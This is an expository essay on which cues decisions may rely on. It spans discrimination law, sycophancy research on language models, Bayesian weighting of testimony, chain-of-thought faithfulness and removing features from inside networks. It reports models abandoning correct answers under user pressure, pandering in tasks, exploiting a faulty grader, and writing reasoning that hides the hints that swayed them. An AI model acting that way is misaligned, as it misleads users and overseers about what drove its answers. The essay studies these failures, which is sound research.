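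Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this kind of treatment can still be unfair, for three reasons. It can reinforce social inequality, for example when poorer people pay more for insurance because they live in subdivided houses. The criterion can seem irrelevant to the people it affects. And a prediction that is right about a group can be wrong about a member, an objection the Supreme Court also raised in *Manhart*. But that objection applies to almost every statistical prediction, so banning every prediction open to it would end insurance pricing.

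One remedy is an open list of grounds. EU anti-discrimination directives name a fixed set, but the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", which lets judges add new grounds. Under an open list, a court could ask an insurer to justify its use of house numbers, but the insurer could not know beforehand which cues it would have to defend. Under a fixed list, companies know which cues to avoid and which they can use without giving a reason.

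An open list of protected grounds also makes a strict ban impractical. The law can forbid employers to consider sex at all because they can make decisions without it. But employers and insurers have to consider some characteristics, so if every characteristic were protected, the law would have to let them justify the ones they use. Judges would then have to decide whether a letter in a house number is a good enough reason for a higher premium. A fixed list was partly a way to spare them such questions.

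### The rules in late 2026

American law on unequal effects has changed quickly. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the version of *Griggs* that Congress wrote into Title VII. ECOA has no such provision, and disparate-impact claims under it depended mainly on Regulation B and on how courts read the statute.

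On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to KPMG (2026), the agency reads the statute's words "on the basis of" as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions, and the rule carries out executive orders on fair lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the regulator took this position for the first time in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

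Under the same rule, lenders that run special credit programs for groups that have trouble getting loans may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Federal credit regulation has thus become stricter about a lender that considers race to help a group and more lenient towards one whose postcode rule happens to exclude it. This is consistent if a reason is wrong because it refers to a protected attribute, but it makes little sense if the wrong lies in who ends up without credit.

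Two lawsuits challenge the change. In the first, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it has been in force since 21 July, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The second suit followed on 29 October. Its plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

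Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down. They argue that the rule pushes them towards decisions that take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument has some force, because a lender can hardly reduce a racial gap without measuring it and then choosing a model partly because the gap is smaller. Whether that counts as deciding on the basis of race is one of the main unsettled questions in this area of law.

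Colorado has moved from preventing unequal effects to requiring disclosure. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and the replacement drops this duty (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies can still be liable for discrimination, and Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) lists a non-discrimination requirement as part of the law.

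The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people when it uses an automated system in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education or health care. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask what categories of data the system used, correct factual errors, and request a review by a trained human who does not simply accept the system's output. The company has to offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The right to correct errors doesn't cover predictions and scores, so a person could use it to fix a wrong address but not to argue that their address shouldn't count.

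The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those that companies use in hiring, education and credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The Act remains in force (EUR-Lex), and the delay does not affect the Article 5 bans that already applied (Steptoe, 2026). New Article 5 bans start on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, but they concern non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material rather than the grounds for decisions.

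The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Until now the Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The change partly solves the problem Kilbertus's lender faced, since nobody can cancel the effect of an attribute without knowing who has it. It treats using an attribute to check a model differently from using it to decide about a person, which a simple ban on inputs would not do.

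These rules leave lenders a lot of room. Suppose a lender in Denver finds in January 2027 that people with older cars repay their loans less often. Federal law would let the lender consider a car's age, but would require it to tell applicants if it refused them for that reason. If this excluded more Black applicants than white ones, Regulation B would no longer require the lender to justify it, though a court could restore that requirement within a year or two. Colorado would also require a notice, a chance to correct the car's date of manufacture, and perhaps a human review. The lender would still have to decide for itself whether a car's age is a better reason for refusing a loan than a short work history or a lack of savings.

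## How language models weigh what others say

The cues in the legal cases were facts about people, such as their sex, their postcode or the age of their car. People often give language models another kind of cue, a statement about what the answer is. For example, a prompt might contain a multiple-choice question and the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." This is testimony, a statement by another person or source used as evidence that what it says is true. Most students would take a professor's opinion seriously. Researchers disagree about whether a model that does the same is reasoning well or taking a shortcut.

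Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, call it a shortcut. They put this sentence, always with the correct answer, before math problems and questions about computer code. If a model was right with the sentence and wrong without it, they classified its reasoning as a shortcut. They use the same term for a model that learned in training that each question's number was its answer, and for one that learned that a faulty grader accepted any number divisible by 5.

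Zhang and colleagues mainly object that the model skips the work and then writes out a plausible derivation, which it does in all three cases. But a question's number is useless for mathematics outside that training set, whereas a professor who believes the answer is B usually has reasons connected with B's being correct. Thomson wanted courts to look for this kind of connection. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because someone who learns from an expert is also right with the hint and wrong without it. The models that relied on hints also tended to become confident of their final answer early in their written reasoning, but so would anyone who trusted the professor.

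Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, take a similar view of models that grade writing. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, each labelled with a source or a date. On everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels that dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 had a larger effect, 72% against 42%. The researchers argue that a faithful judge's choice should not depend on who wrote a response or when, which is counterfactual invariance applied to authorship and date.

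That is a sensible rule for a writing contest. It is less clearly right for factual answers, where a grader who can't check every claim has some reason to trust an expert and to suspect that an explanation from 1950 is out of date. The dates mattered more for factual answers than for short stories, as you would expect if the models used them as evidence. But in most comparisons authorship mattered more for stories, which is harder to justify. Each comparison used only 100 pairs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

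### How far a source should move an answer

Researchers who treat testimony as evidence need a standard for how much it should count, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 70% confident in A on a question whose only options are A and B, and a source that is right with probability $r$ says B. The probability of B should then be

$$
P(B \mid \text{source says } B) = \frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r + 0.7\,(1-r)}
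$$

If the source is right 90% of the time, the probability of B is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, and the model should switch to B. If the source is right 60% of the time, the probability of B is 0.18/0.46, or 39%, so the model should stay with A but lower its confidence from 70% to 61%. With two options, the model should change its answer only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in that answer.

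How much a source's vote should count also depends on the number of options. A source that is right 20% of the time on two-option questions does worse than guessing, so its vote for B is evidence for A. On ten-option questions the same source does twice as well as guessing, so its vote for B is weak evidence for B. Independence matters too. If B starts at 30%, a vote for it from a source that is right 90% of the time raises its probability to 79%, and a vote from a second, independent source with the same accuracy raises it to 97%. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 79%.

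By this standard, a model can err by moving too much or too little. Factual sycophancy occurs when a language model moves towards a user's false belief by more than the evidence warrants. A model that ignored the professor altogether would move too little whenever the professor was reliable enough to justify a move.

### Varying the source and the audience

Many researchers explain sycophancy as approval-seeking that models learn because developers train them on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. They see sycophancy as a fault in a broader and generally useful process, in which a model revises its answer based on new information in the prompt.

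The researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible. They varied the source of the endorsement. In some prompts, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, the user attributed the answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

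Every kind of source led models to change some answers, but credible sources did so far more often than the user's opinion. The user's opinion had somewhat more effect than a friend's or stranger's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record (20%, 50% or 90% correct). The lookup tool was especially influential, but most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer, even though a user can get such a report wrong or make it up.

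Shapira and colleagues also had the user and another source each back a different wrong answer. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have sided with the user.

Another experiment varied who would see the model's answer. In one version, the prompt stated that the user would see it and might reply. In the other, the prompt stated that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts stated that the model's score depended only on being correct. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both versions.

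The models might have ignored the information about who was reading, so the researchers added a second task. The model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. For example, when RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, the better choice depended on the audience. The researchers used this task and a set of comprehension questions to check that models understood who was reading and could act on it.

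The audience experiment is evidence against the idea that models work out in each conversation what will please the reader. Approval could still have mattered in training, because a model that developers rewarded for agreeing with people might have learned to give users' opinions too much weight everywhere, including when no user is watching.

### Less deference to users and less to experts

If deference to users belongs to a general process, a model that defers less to users may also learn less from good sources. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that models had at first got wrong, and had the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. These made up half of the questions. In the other half, as before, the model had been right and the claim was false. They then counted how often each model adopted the position in the prompt:

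| Model | Position came from the user | Position came from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Sonnet 5 accepted almost everything from credible sources and most of what users said. Opus 5 would do far better on a test that measured only sycophancy, but it also rejected credible sources nearly three quarters of the time, including when they would have corrected a mistake.

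The difference between the two models might only reflect how firmly each holds its first answer, so the researchers also tested the same model under different conditions. They used instructions that warned against deferring to the user and, for two small open models, steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. The instructions did not mention other sources, yet models that adopted fewer of the user's positions also adopted fewer of the credible sources' positions. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

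Shapira and colleagues fault Opus 5 for ignoring sources, even though those sources were wrong half the time. They judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is correct. The model doesn't know the correct answer, good evidence sometimes points the wrong way, and an unsupported guess is sometimes true. Outcomes would also be a poor guide in their own test. A model that adopted every claim would correct all its mistakes but abandon all its correct answers, so it would end with half the questions right. A model that never changed its mind would also end with half right, so scoring by outcome would rate the two models as equally good.

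The same reasoning applies to the shortcut experiments. The professor was always right in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* but is always wrong in many other hint experiments. A model that receives one prompt at a time has no information about which kind of experiment it is in, so its use of the hint is equally reasonable in both, whatever the effect on its accuracy.

### Removing a thousand weights

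The correlations show that the two behaviors change together, but not that they share a mechanism. To investigate this, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that support sycophancy in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 cases in which it had given up a correct answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt. They then estimated how much less likely each weight's removal would make those responses. If $\ell$ is the loss on a response, which is higher when the model finds the response less likely, then setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

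$$
-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}
$$

The researchers left alone the weights that seemed most important for ordinary questions and instructions. Among the rest, they set the 1,000 with the highest average scores to zero, out of billions.

On new questions with the original wording, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. When the user challenged an answer it had already given, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Llama's scores on most tests of knowledge, reading and programming changed by no more than about a point, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop.

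The researchers had chosen the weights without using any examples of experts, textbooks or tools. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim supported, before and after the removal. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
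| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User endorses the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The removal weakened every kind of update. In Llama, the effect of a user's false claim fell by 35%, while the effect of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53%, so the removal reduced the behavior people want more than the one it targeted. The result was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively.

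The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights they found matched those from the original search, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples of sycophancy. This suggests that the two behaviors share some weights but probably not all. A more selective intervention may therefore be possible, though nobody has shown one for these models. Both models are also much smaller than the four frontier models, whose weights the researchers could not examine.

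The removal had no consistent effect on flattery about users' work or on excessive agreement with their moral views, so those habits may need separate explanations. Claiming to have an argument also remained an especially effective form of pressure. After the removal, Llama still gave in 55.4% of the time to users who wrote, for example, that they had reasoned their way to an option from the key fact in the question, but didn't give the reasoning. The people in the study by Palta and colleagues also changed their ratings in response to arguments that gave them no new evidence, but they were shown actual arguments.

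### Recognizing a reliable source and using it

A model that gives a good source too little weight may not recognize that the source is good, or may recognize it but not use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In each, sources report on something such as an object's location or which version of a document is current.

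In the central test, two sources contradict each other. One was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. In one request, the researchers asked which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked the model to choose between the two reports. They then exchanged the records, left everything else alone, and measured how much more often the model chose the second source's report, B, when the second source had the better record:

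$$
\Delta = \Pr(\text{choose } B \mid \text{second source better}) - \Pr(\text{choose } B \mid \text{first source better})
$$

A value of 100 percentage points means that the model always followed the better source, and 0 means that the exchange made no difference. These are the results for some of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging the records |
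|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this when choosing between reports. Zhang, Jiang and Lu do not call any choice correct, because the evidence does not settle which report is true. That is probably too cautious. On a question with two answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so a model with no other reason to prefer either report should follow the source that is right seven times in eight. Eight reports are a small sample, but they still favor that source.

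The models also differed in which other cues they used. Track records had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but its choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from separate original observations or from a shared one. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by only 5.7 points when a second person passed on the same observation and by 58.7 points when the second person's report came from a separate one, in line with Bayes' rule. But the order in which the reports appeared in the text also changed its choices by 43.7 points, which is hard to justify because the scenarios gave the time of each event separately.

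Giving a model a rule for weighing evidence helped more than presenting the evidence clearly. In the original scenarios, swapping the track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1.0 point. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised this to 25.6 points, and arranging them as a structured record added nothing further. A general rule for weighing evidence that did not reveal the answer added another 39.2 points. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rule added 47.2 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, never responded to track records, with or without the rule. The researchers tested these changes on only three models from one family, and the scenarios are much tidier than a real conversation. But the results show that a written rule can change which evidence a model relies on, so a model's failure to use a cue need not be permanent.

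### Separating evidence from deference

Sycophancy is harder to measure in ordinary conversation, because a user's opinion may contain real information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing a model's answers to three prompts. The first describes a situation and some evidence, and asks how likely an outcome is. The second adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and the third adds that the user believes it. The shift in the model's answer from the first prompt to the second roughly measures how it responds to anyone's opinion. Any further shift from the second to the third occurs because the opinion is the user's, and *BASIL* counts it as sycophancy.

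A third person's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini by 0.323 in log-odds, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075. One of the smallest models tested, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, hardly responded to a third person (−0.042) but moved by 1.163 when the opinion was attributed to the user. The researchers then trained this Llama model on examples of consistent reasoning. The extra shift for users fell to 0.120, which made the model much less sycophantic on this measure, but mainly because the shift for third parties rose to 0.657. Its total response to a user's opinion fell by only about a third, from 1.161 to 0.776.

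The comparison assumes that a user's opinion is worth exactly as much as a stranger's. That is reasonable when both have only read about the negotiation, but a user who is taking part in it probably knows more than the prompt contains.

BASIL's second measure is whether a model's final probability fits its other judgments. Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 50% and estimates that a friendly remark is 60% likely if a deal is coming and 20% likely if not. After such a remark, these figures imply a probability of 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If the model answers 65%, it has moved too little. If its answer rises to 73% because the user says a deal is coming, it is closer to 75%, but only by accident. Atwell and colleagues call this pattern "right-for-the-wrong-reason" and found it in most models that had updated too little. When models had already moved too far, sycophancy usually increased the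 error.

This second measure needs no correct answers, so it also works for moral questions. But the 75% is based only on the friendly remark and not on the user's opinion, although Atwell and colleagues begin by saying that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. A model that gave an informed user's view the right weight would therefore count as less rational than one that ignored it.

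Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to choose questions on which the user's opinion should count for almost nothing. Their 349 claims are about the world in general, for instance that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. A user is unlikely to have evidence on such a question that a model lacks. For each claim, the researchers had two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write 32 prompts that ranged from skeptical to convinced, and they removed any that contained new evidence. The same two models also read each prompt and each response and estimated how probable its writer seemed to think the claim was. The score is based on the slope $\beta$ in

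$$
\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(v),
$$

where $v$ is the probability expressed in the prompt, $c$ is the one expressed in the response, and logit converts a probability into log-odds. The researchers estimate $\beta$ for each claim, average the results and multiply by 100.

In August 2026, leading models' scores in conversation ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. A score of +28 means that if a user's apparent belief in an evenly balanced claim rose from 20% to 80%, the model's belief would rise from about 40% to about 60%. Every model scored higher when users gave it a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to +19 and GLM-5.2 to +70. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and tells the model to write a report recommending discharge. If the model thinks the symptoms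 do indicate a risk, it should mention it in the report.

BASIL is meant to subtract the legitimate influence of users' views, so it can cover questions on which users have information. The Pander Score leaves out most such questions and so needs no subtraction, but a score near zero is ideal only for the kind of claim it includes. A medical assistant, for example, should give weight to a patient's description of their own pain. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well. The results for Opus 5 make this a practical concern, and a good test of sycophancy should include reliable sources that the model ought to follow.

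### Whether a model has to mention the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text often doesn't mention a professor's opinion that affected the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and somewhat more explicit hints, all pointing to wrong answers. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, and an answer described as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key in 79.4%.

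These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The 53.9% comes from a stricter judge, which checked whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. A method that first searched the text for phrases such as "the professor said" gave 97.3% for the same hint. Keyword counts also suggest that models mention hints much more often in their preliminary reasoning (about 87.5%) than in the final answer (about 28.6%), which is the only part many users read.

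Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they sampled 16 responses to a question with a professor's hint, one small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once, though two others stayed below 50%. They also took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and added it to the same question with the hint removed. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence.

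This is good evidence against treating every omission as a sign that the reasoning is fake. The program that detected mentions found only 31% of them, but the main comparisons gave the same result when the researchers restricted them to texts with no hint words. Still, the finding does not help a reader tell where the conclusion of a single response came from.

Leaving out the professor's influence can mislead that reader even if the model was right to trust the professor. Suppose a student is undecided between A and B and hears from a professor, who is right 90% of the time, that the answer is B. The student should now be 90% confident in B. The student mentions this to a model, which adopts B because of the professor but presents its own derivation. If the student takes the model for an independent source that is right 80% of the time, their confidence rises to 97%, although they have learned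 nothing new. The doctor who counted a portable scanner twice made the same mistake. The model could prevent it by writing "I am relying on your professor here."

### Who sets the prior and the reliability

Bayes' rule specifies how to combine a model's initial confidence with a source's reliability, but someone has to supply both numbers. Shapira and colleagues say these numbers are usually unknown in conversation, and they use the rule only as an ideal for judging whether an update is warranted.

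Some mistakes are still clear. Suppose a question has four options and a source is right with probability $r$, and when wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Its endorsement should multiply the odds of an option by $3r/(1-r)$. If the source is right 90% of the time, the factor is 27, or 3.3 in log-odds. A bare "I believe the answer is" from a user moved Llama by 5.59 in log-odds towards a wrong answer, a factor of about 270. This would be appropriate if users were right about 99% of the time, which is too high for people who are asking for help with the question, even if their exact accuracy is unknown.

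The same calculation for Qwen, which moved by 16.37, would imply that its users are almost never wrong. More likely, Qwen's probabilities are extreme to begin with and do not measure confidence in any ordinary sense. This matters because BASIL takes the model's prior as given, so it does not penalize an absurd prior as long as the model updates it consistently. Comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right would give a better prior, but this requires questions with known answers, and moral questions have no answers that everyone accepts.

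The reliability of a source is even harder to establish, because the model usually learns about the source from the prompt. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes training a model to follow a source according to its stated reliability relative to the model's own prior, which is close to what Bayes' rule recommends. But the stated reliability is also testimony. Suppose half of the users who write "a professor says B" have invented the professor and picked B at random. On a question with two options, these professors are right 70% of the time instead of 90%, which lowers the probability of B in the first example from 79% to 50%. A developer could estimate how often users invent professors, but a model can't find out from a single conversation. *Resist, Update, Reject* also cites a warning that models may respond to language that sounds methodical, which would be another shortcut instead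 of a judgment of actual reliability.

Even with both numbers, the best estimate isn't always what the user needs. Someone who wants to know the answer should get a response that takes the professor's view into account, but someone who asks the model to check the professor's answer needs an assessment that doesn't rely on it, even if the model is then more likely to be wrong. A researcher testing whether a model can do mathematics also has good reason to classify the hint as a shortcut. Shapira and colleagues write that the weight of such signals depends partly on "the epistemic role we want the system to play". The prompt about the Stanford professor doesn't specify that role, so the user has to state it or the developer has to choose a default. Some developers set such defaults in written rules about which sources their models should trust.

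## How developers write acceptable reasons into a model

A developer who wants to decide in advance which cues a model may use can write the decision down in several forms. The choice of form affects who makes the judgment:

| Form | What someone writes down | Who decides whether a cue may count |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden cues | Inputs or features that the model must not use | The person who marks them |
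| Permitted causal paths | A causal graph, with each path allowed or forbidden | The people who draw the graph and label the paths |
| Test conditions | Examples and a pass mark | The people who choose the examples and set the mark |
| Written principles | Instructions in ordinary language | The authors, and then the model whenever it applies them |

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and a woman with a two-year gap between jobs applies. She may have been caring for a child or recovering from an illness, or her last employer may have dismissed her for poor work and nobody else would hire her. Among 100 applicants with such a gap, say 60 were caring for a child, 25 were ill and 15 had done poor work. Among 100 applicants without a gap, only 5 had done poor work. In these invented figures, applicants with a gap are three times as likely to have done poor work, but treating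 the gap as a sign of poor work would still be wrong for 85 of the 100 who have one.

The company could put the employment gap on a list of forbidden cues and delete it from the inputs. The model could still infer the gap, because someone who graduated in 2010 and has 14 years of experience in 2026 must have spent two years doing something else. A list may also exclude relevant information, since two years without flying matter for a pilot, whatever the reason.

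A causal graph would have arrows from childcare, illness and poor work to the gap, and the company could permit only the path that starts from poor work. But the model's data shows the gap and not its cause. If the model marks down everyone who has a gap, 85 of the 100 applicants lose points for a reason the company has forbidden. Following the rule requires evidence about the cause, such as a reference from the last employer, and once the model has a reference, the gap adds little. The company could ask applicants for the reason, but it would then be collecting medical and family information that it has promised not to use. Or it could treat the gap as a resolving variable and let it count against everyone who has one.

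With test conditions, nobody has to say what the gap means. A parents' organization could collect applications from 200 people who did well after returning from childcare, and require the model to recommend at least 80% of them. Managers could collect 200 applications from people who did poorly, and require the model to reject at least 80%. If the two sets of applications look alike, the model will recommend about the same share of each, so it can't pass both tests. The company would learn that it needs better information or has to choose between rejecting people who would do well and recommending people who would do poorly.

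A written principle might be "Do not hold time spent on care or illness against an applicant." A language model can apply this to a cover letter that explains a gap in employment. But the model has only the applicant's word, and someone fired for poor work can give the same explanation. The principle also doesn't cover applicants who give no reason. The model will either assume a bad reason or ignore the gap, and the company may never find out which.

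### Removing features from inside a model

A cue that is spread across the whole input is hard to forbid. A biography reveals someone's gender through pronouns, names and many other words, so a matrix that marks irrelevant positions would have to cover much of the text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHIFT that lets a person forbid concepts inside the network instead. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to, but the researchers could interpret almost none of the model's individual neurons.

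To test SHIFT, they trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predicted the labels equally well, so the data did not show which one the classifier should use. The classifier was a simple one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They calculated which features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy, and found 67.
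2. They read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, looked at which words became more or less likely without it, and judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same male professors and female nurses.

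They tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender labels about 50% of the time:

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Agrees with gender | Correct on worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
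| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This gave the same accuracy on profession, 88.5%, but only 62.9% on the worst-off group. So people who read the features did at least as well as a procedure that had the gender labels. That is good evidence for the method, but the readers were the researchers themselves, who knew how they had chosen the biographies. The test case was also uncontroversial, since few people would argue that gender makes someone a nurse.

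Marks and colleagues write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*", not that they predict too poorly. This makes a person's intention the standard. Someone reviewing a hiring model's features would probably remove one that responds to "maternity leave" and keep one that responds to "dismissed for misconduct". If a feature responded to any long interval between two dates, people would again argue about employment gaps.

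Reading features is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. For each feature, Claude saw five passages that activated it and five words it promoted, and rated from 0 to 4 how strongly it related to gender and to profession. The researchers compared these ratings with their own labels for 60 examples. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even after they had adjusted Claude's instructions in light of earlier disagreements. That is not much better than people's agreement with each other about hate speech. Claude often missed a connection, so the researchers counted any feature rated above 0 as related.

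Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the procedure part of a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, but dropped the language-model judge because of its cost and possible biases. Their version trains a separate classifier to predict gender and removes the features that contribute most to it. Nobody judges the features one by one any more, because someone has already decided that gender is the unwanted signal in this dataset. The method also needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

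$$
S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}
$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies on profession before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. The original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found serious faults in this score. At the standard setting, which removes ten features, the score got worse during training for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial data with known features, removing many features at once gave better autoencoders lower scores. Chanin advises researchers not to evaluate autoencoders with this score, though *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) used it for that purpose a few months later. The original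 experiment avoids these faults because it measured the effect on a classifier directly. But results on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, give reason to doubt that automatic selection works as well. With a standard autoencoder, removing ten features gave an average score of only 0.17, and removing 500 gave 0.35. The experiments are not directly comparable, partly because SHIFT used autoencoders at many places in the model and this test used one.

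### Principles for models that answer anything

Developers can't list the relevant cues for every kind of question people ask general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they also write general principles. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it calls "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a document it calls a constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say the Model Spec covers areas including conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, honesty and factuality. They also present tests of how well models follow it, which can detect departures from the document but can't establish that the document is right.

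*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, discusses the Model Spec's chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Whom the model should believe is a separate question. A user may be entitled to choose a report's topic but be wrong about the facts in it, and a website may be an excellent source even though it has no right to give the model orders. Developers therefore need a separate principle for evidence. "Rely less on users' opinions" would be a risky one, because models that deferred less to users also tended to learn less from reliable sources.

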